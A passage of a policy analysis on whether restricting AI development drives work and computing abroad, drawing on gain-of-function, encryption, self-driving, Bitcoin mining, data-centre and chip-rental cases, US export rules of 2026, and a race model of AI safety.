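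NIH first identified 18 projects that might have to stop. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them, on influenza or MERS, had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. To grant an exception, the head of the funding agency had to state in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. By Collins's count, the other 11 projects received no exception, but they may not have stopped completely, because a project could include experiments that the pause didn't cover.

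Scientists outside the United States were capable of similar work. In 2012 a Dutch team in Rotterdam, partly funded by NIH, published experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2013 a Chinese team in Harbin published work on hybrid influenza viruses that spread between guinea pigs. Both teams did these experiments before the pause, so neither was taking up work that the pause had stopped.

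To measure leakage, researchers would need to compare foreign projects before and after October 2014, and the American notices contain no such comparison. With so few projects, a single decision could also change the result substantially. Leakage would have been 9% if a foreign laboratory had taken up one of the 11 projects, and 55% if it had taken up six. The number of projects would also be a poor measure of risk, since one experiment can be far more dangerous than ten others together.

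The government paused funding to gain time to weigh the risks and benefits and write a policy for funding decisions, not to end the research. HHS expected this to take 12 months, but it took 38. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when HHS published a framework for reviewing proposals to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic viruses. Burki reported in a medical journal that scientists remained split over whether the benefits justified the risks. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, some experts who welcomed the framework said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

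A government could use a short pause on AI training in the same way, to give itself time to write a lasting rule. Whether the rule made later work at home safer would then matter more than whether some work moved abroad during the pause. The American example suggests that a pause can lead to a rule, but that the rule may come later than planned.

### Encryption, up to 2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key therefore has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

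Until 1996 the United States treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions and controlled their export, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved the controls to the Commerce Department and allowed companies to export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted plans for products with "key recovery", a feature that lets someone other than the user obtain the key. In 1998 a machine that cost only about $250,000 to build broke a 56-bit key by brute force.

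Under the controls, American companies could still make strong encryption and sell it at home, but they could not freely sell the same product abroad. A company that wanted foreign customers could weaken the product for everyone, maintain a weaker version for export, or arrange for foreigners to make the strong version.

Some American companies had encryption products developed abroad. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports that PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products from countries with lighter controls. In 1998, an advisory committee to the Commerce Department found that other companies had formed partnerships in which a foreign supplier added encryption to American software. The committee considered the legal risks high, but companies were willing to take them. The companies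 kept their headquarters in the United States, but some of the skilled work went to Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

The controls may also have discouraged American software makers from improving security features for foreign customers, according to a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. American companies also lost some contracts because export licences were slow. A foreign customer might allow 30 days for bids, while officials often took 90 days to decide on a licence. But the study found that American software still dominated world markets.

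Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling more encryption products. Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 in 35 countries in May 1999, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. Several foreign companies used the American controls in their advertising. The Estonian company Cybernetica promised long keys and "no backdoors".

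The German company Brokat shows how a restriction can help a rival build a wider business. The export versions of American browsers lacked strong encryption, so Brokat, founded in 1994, supplied it to German banks. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption then brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, because it had used its early advantage to sell banks other products. An AI developer that took over customers from a restricted competitor might also sell them other products, and keep them after the restriction ended.

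Hoffman and colleagues' count is better evidence of foreign capability than of leakage. They searched for foreign products for about three weeks and did not repeat the search for American ones, though they expected the number of those had also increased. The internet was growing quickly, so foreign companies would have produced more encryption even without the controls. A lobby group that opposed the controls, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey. The advisory committee warned that simply counting foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' impact.

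On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department greatly simplified the controls on encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that remained: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. A company selling to an ordinary foreign business now had much less reason to develop its product abroad.

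According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), one purpose of the controls was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, and senior intelligence officials accepted that it would spread eventually. The existence of 805 foreign products therefore does not by itself show that the controls had failed by then. Weak encryption in popular American software may have kept many foreign messages readable for several more years, while making the people who sent them less secure.

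### Uber's self-driving cars, 2016 to 2018

California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to get a $150 permit and to report crashes and how often a human driver had to take over. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars did not count as autonomous because a person had to monitor them. The state rejected the argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed them.

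Uber moved 16 cars to the next state but left its headquarters and most of its engineers where they were. Moving the cars cost very little, and a $150 permit probably wouldn't have made Uber move them if it had been expensive. Uber may also have objected more to reporting its failures than to paying the fee.

All 16 of Uber's test cars left California, but the company soon applied for the permit and returned to the state's roads in March 2017, so it ended up testing in both states. The rule still applied to the roughly 20 other companies that already had permits when Uber left, and they continued to report crashes to California.

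On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to intervene. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

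The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", which had led the company to assess risks badly and supervise its operators poorly. It found that Herzberg had contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona transport department had contributed by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

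Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), while Cruise, a competitor, used two. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The company later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

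The investigation is much stronger evidence about the crash than about the effect of Uber's move. We can't know whether Herzberg would have lived if Uber had stayed in California, partly because Uber was also testing there by the time of the crash. California's permit did not guarantee that Uber would keep a second operator in the car or leave Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber's own choices did more to cause the crash than its location did, and its safety culture would have been the same in any state.

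Even so, the NTSB's finding about Arizona supports part of the case against local rules. Testing moved to a state whose oversight the agency later judged insufficient, and somebody died there. No national rule filled the gap. The NTSB noted that federal guidance provided no way to evaluate a self-driving system and that some states had written their own requirements. It asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies testing these systems, a request NHTSA (2020) acknowledged in its reply. Such a rule would have applied to Uber in both states.

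### What made moving easy

| Case | Cost of moving | Need for public money | Capable rivals elsewhere | Safety of the new location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | High for a laboratory, low for one part of a joint project | High, except at rich universities | Some, with small budgets | Made little difference to the moral objection |
| Gain-of-function research | High, because of containment | High | A few | No documented moves to judge |
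| Encryption | Low, through foreign subsidiaries and partners | Low | Many | Made little difference, since the concern was who used the product |
| Self-driving tests | Very low | Low | Several, but they were already testing in California | Insufficient state oversight |

Work moved most readily when it was cheap to move and did not need public money, as with encryption and self-driving tests. Stem-cell scientists and virus researchers needed expensive laboratories and usually grants, so a government could restrict them by withholding money. Some stem-cell scientists found other funding, and their research recovered in their own country.

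Frontier training runs need special facilities, as virus experiments do, but private investors pay for them, so withholding public grants would do little to stop them. Published model weights are more like encryption software, because people in other countries can improve them even if the original developer doesn't move.

The last column of the table matters more for AI than it did for stem cells or encryption, because the danger from AI development, like that from a virus experiment or a test car, depends on who does the work and who oversees it. Someone who objects to destroying embryos objects just as much when it happens in Singapore, and a German encryption program hides messages as well as an American one.

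### Why famous cases mislead

These four cases are not a fair sample of restrictions. People remember Uber because it put its cars on trucks and one of the cars later killed someone, but few remember the companies that stayed in California with their permits. Newspapers are more likely to cover a scientist who leaves for Britain than one who does fewer experiments. The same problem affects other well-known examples, such as China's ban on cryptocurrency mining and the American aerosol bans of 1978.

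News coverage can make moves look much more common than they are. For example, a rule might cover 100 projects, of which 60 comply, 30 stop and 10 move. If newspapers report five of the moves, one of the closures and none of the projects that comply, readers might conclude that most of the restricted work moved, when only a tenth of it did.

However, some moves go unnoticed. American encryption companies had legal reasons not to advertise their foreign partnerships, and a scientist who sends one step of a project to a colleague abroad appears in the statistics only as a co-author. An AI company that moved some of its training to a rented data centre overseas could be just as hard to spot. People who rely on news reports will therefore probably overestimate how often whole projects leave and learn very little about how often parts of them do.

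## Where computing went when it was restricted

A developer that cannot easily move its company may still be able to move its computing, though people debating local rules disagree about how hard that is. Since 2019 several governments have restricted large-scale computing, some to save electricity and one to hold back a rival country.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining. Provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and the national government confirmed the ban in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre, estimated each country's share of the world's mining power before and after the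 crackdown.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The world's total mining power fell by 38% in June 2021 and recovered by about the end of the year. A mining computer needs little more than electricity and an internet connection, so Chinese owners could ship their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas. Miners already abroad also bought more machines.

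The zero for August is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to a few mining pools, groups that combine their computing and share the rewards. Those pools covered well under half of the world's mining, and a miner who connects through a server in another country appears to be in that country. China's share then rose from zero to 22% in September 2021, far too fast for miners to have rebuilt the industry. Cambridge's researchers concluded that many Chinese miners had kept working covertly and at first hid their location. Some of the apparent growth in other countries was therefore probably mining in China routed through foreign servers.

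If the world total was the same in January 2022 as in April 2021, China lost 25 percentage points and other countries gained 25, a leakage rate of 100%. But Bitcoin's design makes such a rate very likely. At the time, the network paid out about 900 new bitcoins a day however much computing the miners did. If 46% of the machines stop, each remaining machine earns 85% more bitcoins, so its owner has a strong reason to buy another. Frontier AI has no such fixed prize. A developer may gain customers when a rival cancels a training run, but its income doesn't rise automatically.

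The ban also seems to have made mining dirtier. Chinese miners had used a lot of hydropower in the rainy season. Alex de Vries and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that the renewable share of Bitcoin mining's electricity fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021, and that emissions per unit of electricity rose by about 17%. These estimates depend on Cambridge's map, so they share its weakness. If they are roughly right, the ban increased the climate damage from mining, although China also wanted to reduce financial speculation and its own energy use.

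### Singapore and Johor

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres. By 2020 its data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity. Singapore lifted the pause in January 2022 but kept tight control over new building, and in 2023 it chose four operators to build a total of about 80 megawatts of capacity. Existing data centres kept running throughout, and the country still has more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity.

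Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had roughly 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 the research firm DC Byte put its capacity at about 1,600 megawatts, a figure that includes sites under construction or only planned. Johor is close enough to serve customers in Singapore without a noticeable delay, and its land and power are cheaper.

Singapore's limits almost certainly pushed some projects to Johor, but they can't explain all 1,600 megawatts there, which is more than Singapore had built in total. Most of the growth came after the pause ended, when demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Much of the demand in Johor came from Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips at home.

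Operators built new data centres in Johor rather than moving existing ones there, much as companies facing carbon rules put new investment elsewhere. A host can also become less welcoming. By late 2024, a Johor state committee had rejected nearly 30% of the data centre applications it received, citing the need to protect water and power supplies.

### Local moratoria in the United States

In the United States, most restrictions on data centres come from towns and counties. Tom's Hardware reported, without giving a source, that the number of moratoria had passed 500 by November 2026. A moratorium usually stops new permits for a limited period, and a county can adopt one without ever having received a proposal, so 500 moratoria could mean far fewer than 500 lost projects.

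There seems to be no study of where the blocked projects went. Two cases suggest that developers first look nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a planned data centre, and the developer continued at the same site under the county's rules. Microsoft withdrew a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn and said it would look for another site in the same part of the state. Two cases are weak evidence, and neither place had used a moratorium, but a developer that can build nearby has little reason to go abroad.

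American technology companies are also building abroad, but it is hard to tell how many of those projects they would have built in the United States if towns there had been more willing to accept them.

Some places set conditions on data centers instead of banning them. Tom's Hardware reports that one Pennsylvania town listed 43 demands a developer would have to meet, and that New York State advised municipalities to ask for $1 million of community investment per megawatt. That would be $100 million for a 100-megawatt site. A site that size full of AI chips costs billions of dollars, so most developers could pay.

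### How Chinese developers rented chips abroad

The largest known shift of AI computing in response to a rule began with American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A foreign government imposed these restrictions, while the Chinese developers' own government wanted them to have more computing. The case is therefore good evidence about how easily computing moves, but weaker evidence about what happens when a country restricts its own developers.

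Chinese companies that train models abroad usually lease chips in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models this way in Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report republished in The Irish Times. Its sources said that offshore training rose steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Given that timing, the controls probably caused much of the shift.

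DeepSeek, a leading developer, was able to train its models in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and was working with Huawei on Chinese replacements. Some other work stayed in China because Chinese law bars companies from taking private data out of the country. A developer that customises a model on a Chinese client's data therefore has to train it there.

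The deals have grown large. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Aolani Cloud, founded in late 2023, would operate the chips. It had been leasing older Nvidia chips to ByteDance since February 2025.

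In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent also has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia.

Some computing also went to Europe. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced one arrangement to a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale, which was also OpenAI's partner in Stargate UK. The customer was Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not name ByteDance directly when it filed to sell shares in the United States.

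Some of this computing would have been done outside China anyway. According to The Decoder, ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It would have needed some foreign data centres to serve its overseas customers even if it could have bought any chip it wanted in China.

### Estimates of the scale

Cloud companies don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers, so researchers have to guess from reported deals. The most detailed attempt, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

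| Source of China's computing | H100-equivalents (middle estimate) |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 |

Rented computing is the largest source, at about 36% of the total of 2.8 million. It is also the most uncertain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned a plausible size to each known cluster, added a multiplier for unreported clusters, and simulated the total many times. The estimate depends heavily on that multiplier and on a few very large sites, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor.

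King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead set lower and upper limits on the amount. Journalists' reports added up to at least 670,000 H100-equivalents, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is the roughly 9 million available for commercial rent worldwide. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit. Chinese companies would have to rent everything on the market to reach the upper one.

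Both figures describe access to chips, which developers may use to train models or to run finished ones. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use overseas chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending signals that far. A reader objected that the delay hardly matters for training and that China's limits on exporting data matter more. The reader seems to be right, because the chips that must exchange data quickly are all in the same building, and the engineers in China only have to send instructions and collect results. The Financial Times' sources also say that Alibaba and ByteDance train models overseas.

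To turn these figures into a leakage rate, researchers would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought for use at home if the United States had allowed it. If the controls stopped them from buying 3 million H100-equivalents, and they rented 1 million abroad as a result, the leakage rate would be 33%. If they would have rented half of that million anyway, to serve foreign customers, the rate would be 17%. If the controls stopped them from buying only 1.5 million, and they rented the whole million because of the controls, it would be 67%.

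These inputs are invented, but the lower rates look more plausible. King estimates that the computing Chinese companies own in 2026 will be less than 5% of the American total, and companies as ambitious as ByteDance and Alibaba would surely have bought far more without the controls. So the controls probably reduced the computing available to Chinese developers by much more than renting restored.

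Statistics on where chips are can hide this effect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Such figures count a chip in Johor as Malaysian even if only ByteDance uses it. Counting by owner doesn't solve the problem, because Epoch AI's totals for China exclude computing that Chinese companies rent offshore, as *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains. On ChinaTalk's numbers, that would omit more than a third of the computing those companies can use.

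### Rules about buying chips, 2023 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first restricted chip exports mainly by destination. From 17 November 2023 it also required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The requirement also covers companies based in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

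The rule covered supplying chips to a company and did not expressly mention renting them out. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose quickly among the world's importers of advanced American chips, while data centres there sold computing to China. The bureau's earlier advice on remote access gave companies good reason to think this was legal, and an Nvidia spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the rules allowed it "by design".

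BIS then accidentally created a second gap. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement into a different part of the regulations, and when BIS said it would not enforce that rule, some companies wondered whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that exporters still needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States.

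The effect of the confusion is unclear. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips through the gap (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Reuters also reports that Chris McGuire, the former official who commented on the September summit, thought Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale". But Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. If so, either most of the purchases went through other sellers or the source's figure is too high. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

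The American government loosened another control around the same time. In January 2026 BIS stopped normally refusing licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to decide case by case. Sellers had to meet several conditions, including safeguards on who could use the chips remotely (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Chinese companies that can buy H200s at home have less reason to rent them in Malaysia, but Blackwell chips remained off limits, so companies still had their strongest reason to go abroad.

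Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also told its cloud partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and has not confirmed it. The limit applied only to new deals, but it would still have seriously constrained data centres in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies were the biggest customers. One Singapore-based group said it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

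By November, Chinese companies expected tighter rules. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* describes companies contacting overseas data centres to reserve capacity before any change. Companies that expect a restriction may briefly do more of what it is meant to reduce.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau's stated aim was to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026, in a press release). The rule works through the supply of chips:

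1. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China, or in the other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).
2. The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knows.
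3. The rule continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre later starts to supply restricted customers above the threshold, it needs a licence itself.

Data centres that already supplied that much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is much firmer than the guidance in May. Chinese companies may not have gained much by reserving capacity early, because a five-to-seven-year lease is worth little if the data centre can't get a licence to honour it.

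Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, but exempts American-owned companies that report their shipments. This requirement could push new data centres to neighbouring countries, though BIS can add more countries to the list (National Law Review, 2026). The 12-million threshold applies worldwide, so moving a data centre from Malaysia to Norway would not avoid it.

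The rule has two gaps. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems if the provider files a report, and ByteDance might qualify for some of its computing because its main product is an app that recommends videos. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor could therefore try to rent one in Virginia without breaking this rule. The work would then be under the jurisdiction of American courts and regulators, who could monitor it more easily than they can in Malaysia.

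BIS also claims that much of the earlier renting was already illegal. It says the 2023 rule always covered chips in a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing. Few of the companies involved are likely to have understood the rule that way, given the bureau's earlier advice. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

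Earlier doubts about the bureau's power over remote access also apply to this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not acted on it. BIS would have clearer authority to restrict chip sales, which it has controlled for years, than to tell a foreign data centre whom it may serve.

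### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to pass a combined TPP of 12 million.

Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers, for which 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations per second. Chips spend much of their time during training waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of their peak speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a data centre at the threshold could therefore perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is under a quarter of the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act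 presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

This assumes that one developer has all the chips, uses them for nothing else and never has to stop. That developer would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. With 8-bit numbers, the chips would work up to twice as fast, and the 90-day total would be at most 4.7 × 10^24 operations, still under half the EU's threshold.

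The threshold is too low for a frontier training run but high enough for serious work. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would need about five months at this scale. The reported deals are many times larger:

| Arrangement | Chips | Multiple of the 12-million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | 6 |
| Tencent with a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
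| ByteDance in Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 B200s | 108 |
| Tencent with Oracle in Southeast Asia | 100,000, type not stated | About 130 if H100s, 300 if B200s |

On the same assumptions, the planned Malaysian cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. A Chinese developer could then train a model that meets SB 53's computing threshold without any restricted chips entering China.

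A developer could rent from several data centres that each stay below the threshold, but this would be less useful than their total computing capacity suggests. Training one large model across separate sites is slow unless fast connections join them, and the rule counts data centres as one if they pool their resources through such connections. Smaller jobs, such as running finished models for customers, are much easier to divide between sites.

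### Who can restrict rented computing

Renting chips abroad gave Chinese developers most of the benefit of relocating, at very little cost. A developer in Paris could likewise avoid needing a licence to train in France by renting chips in Norway.

But France would have authority over the developer itself, so it could require the licence for any model that a company based in France trains anywhere, and then question the company's staff or fine it. BIS had no such authority over ByteDance in Beijing. It had to work through Nvidia, server makers and data centres in a dozen countries, and it took three years to get from controlling who could buy the chips to controlling who could rent them. A home government that applied its rule to the company from the start could avoid most of that delay, though the company might then have a reason to move its headquarters as well.

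The United States could try to restrict computing rented abroad only because foreign data centre operators want American chips. Few other governments have comparable leverage. Britain could forbid its own developers to rent computing in Johor, but it could not make a Malaysian data centre turn away Chinese or American developers.

It is too early to know what Chinese developers will do under the new rule. They have plenty of data centre space at home but too few chips to fill it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, more than in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Tom's Hardware reports that China's chip companies will supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about a million made abroad, against demand of well over 5 million.

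Before the rule, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had been discussing renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models for customers. Eight thousand B200s would be 24 times the threshold, so the data centre would now need a licence for such a rental too. If BIS refuses most licences after February 2027, Chinese developers will have to use slower domestic chips, rent in the United States, or train less.

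## Whether rivals abroad fill the gap or adopt the same rule

A restriction can fail even if no developers or chips move abroad, because rivals in other countries continue their own work. It can also have effects beyond the country that passed it if other governments adopt the same rule.

### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

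Teams in the model also differ in how much they mind losing, which is termed enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1, capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The probability of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger only matters to the team if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

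The race is also more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The probability of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A leader who knows that a rival is close has to cut safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting further. More teams can make the race safer, though, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that had no need to take risks.

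Under the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues, who did not model this case, a rule that binds only one team can reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the probability of disaster is 90%. If a law forces the leader to adopt total safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.9, so the probability of disaster falls to about 10%. The country with the law loses the race, but its rival gives up little safety to win.

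If the leader is ahead by 0.7, the same law does harm. The leader would have won with a safety level of 0.7, but under the law the rival can win only by cutting its safety level to just below 0.3, which raises the probability of disaster from 30% to about 70%. A third team can also remove the law's benefit in a close race. If that team is only 0.05 behind the second, the two unrestricted teams race each other and the probability of disaster is 95%.

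These results depend on a race with one winner and one decision about safety. In 2020 The Anh Han and colleagues published a model with many rounds, in which teams that skip precautions move faster but risk a setback, and teams copy whatever has worked for others. When the race could be won quickly, teams that ignored safety tended to win. A rule requiring precautions was useful only at intermediate levels of risk, because teams took precautions for their own sake when the risk was high enough, and society gained from the extra speed when it was low enough. In longer races, society did better under some conditions by encouraging risk-taking. A foreign rival might therefore be careful without a treaty if it expects its own failures to harm it badly.

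### How long a stop holds back the frontier

Suppose the leading country stops frontier development for T months. Its closest rival is G months behind and advances at a fraction s of the leader's former pace. The world's most advanced AI then stops improving for G/s months or T months, whichever is shorter. The table shows the result for a 12-month stop.

| Rival's gap (G) | Standstill if the rival keeps the leader's pace (s = 1) | Standstill at half the pace (s = 0.5) |
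|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months |

The frontier stands still until the rival catches up, then advances at the rival's pace. If the rival starts four months behind (G = 4) and moves as fast as the leading country did before it stopped (s = 1), it catches up after four months and spends the other eight advancing the frontier. The world ends the year four months behind where it would have been, and the rival is eight months ahead of the country that stopped. If the rival moves at half that speed (s = 0.5), it needs eight months to catch up and makes only two months' worth of progress in the remaining four. The world then ends the year ten months behind, and the rival leads by two months.

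A leader can slow down for much longer than it can stop before losing its lead. If the leader continues at half its former pace and the rival advances at three quarters of that former pace, the rival gains a quarter of a month every month and takes 28 months to close a seven-month gap. If the rival also advances at half the leader's former pace, it never catches up.

The rival could also speed up. If its government responded with enough money and chips to raise s to 2, a four-month gap would close in two months.

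### How far behind China is

The gap G in this calculation is the time since the leader had the capability that the rival has now. The time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level is G/s, which equals G only if the rival matches the leader's pace. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare smooth trend lines rather than individual models.

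On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months in November 2026, and expects that tighter limits on renting chips and copying American models could widen it to nine months.

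The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including some non-public ones that developers could not have trained a model on. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's results suggest that the gap is widening, while results from the company Artificial Analysis suggest that it is fairly steady.

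The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a smaller gap, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It put leading Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate covers cybersecurity tasks, so it may not hold for AI in general. Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, reached first place on a widely followed coding leaderboard within hours of its release.

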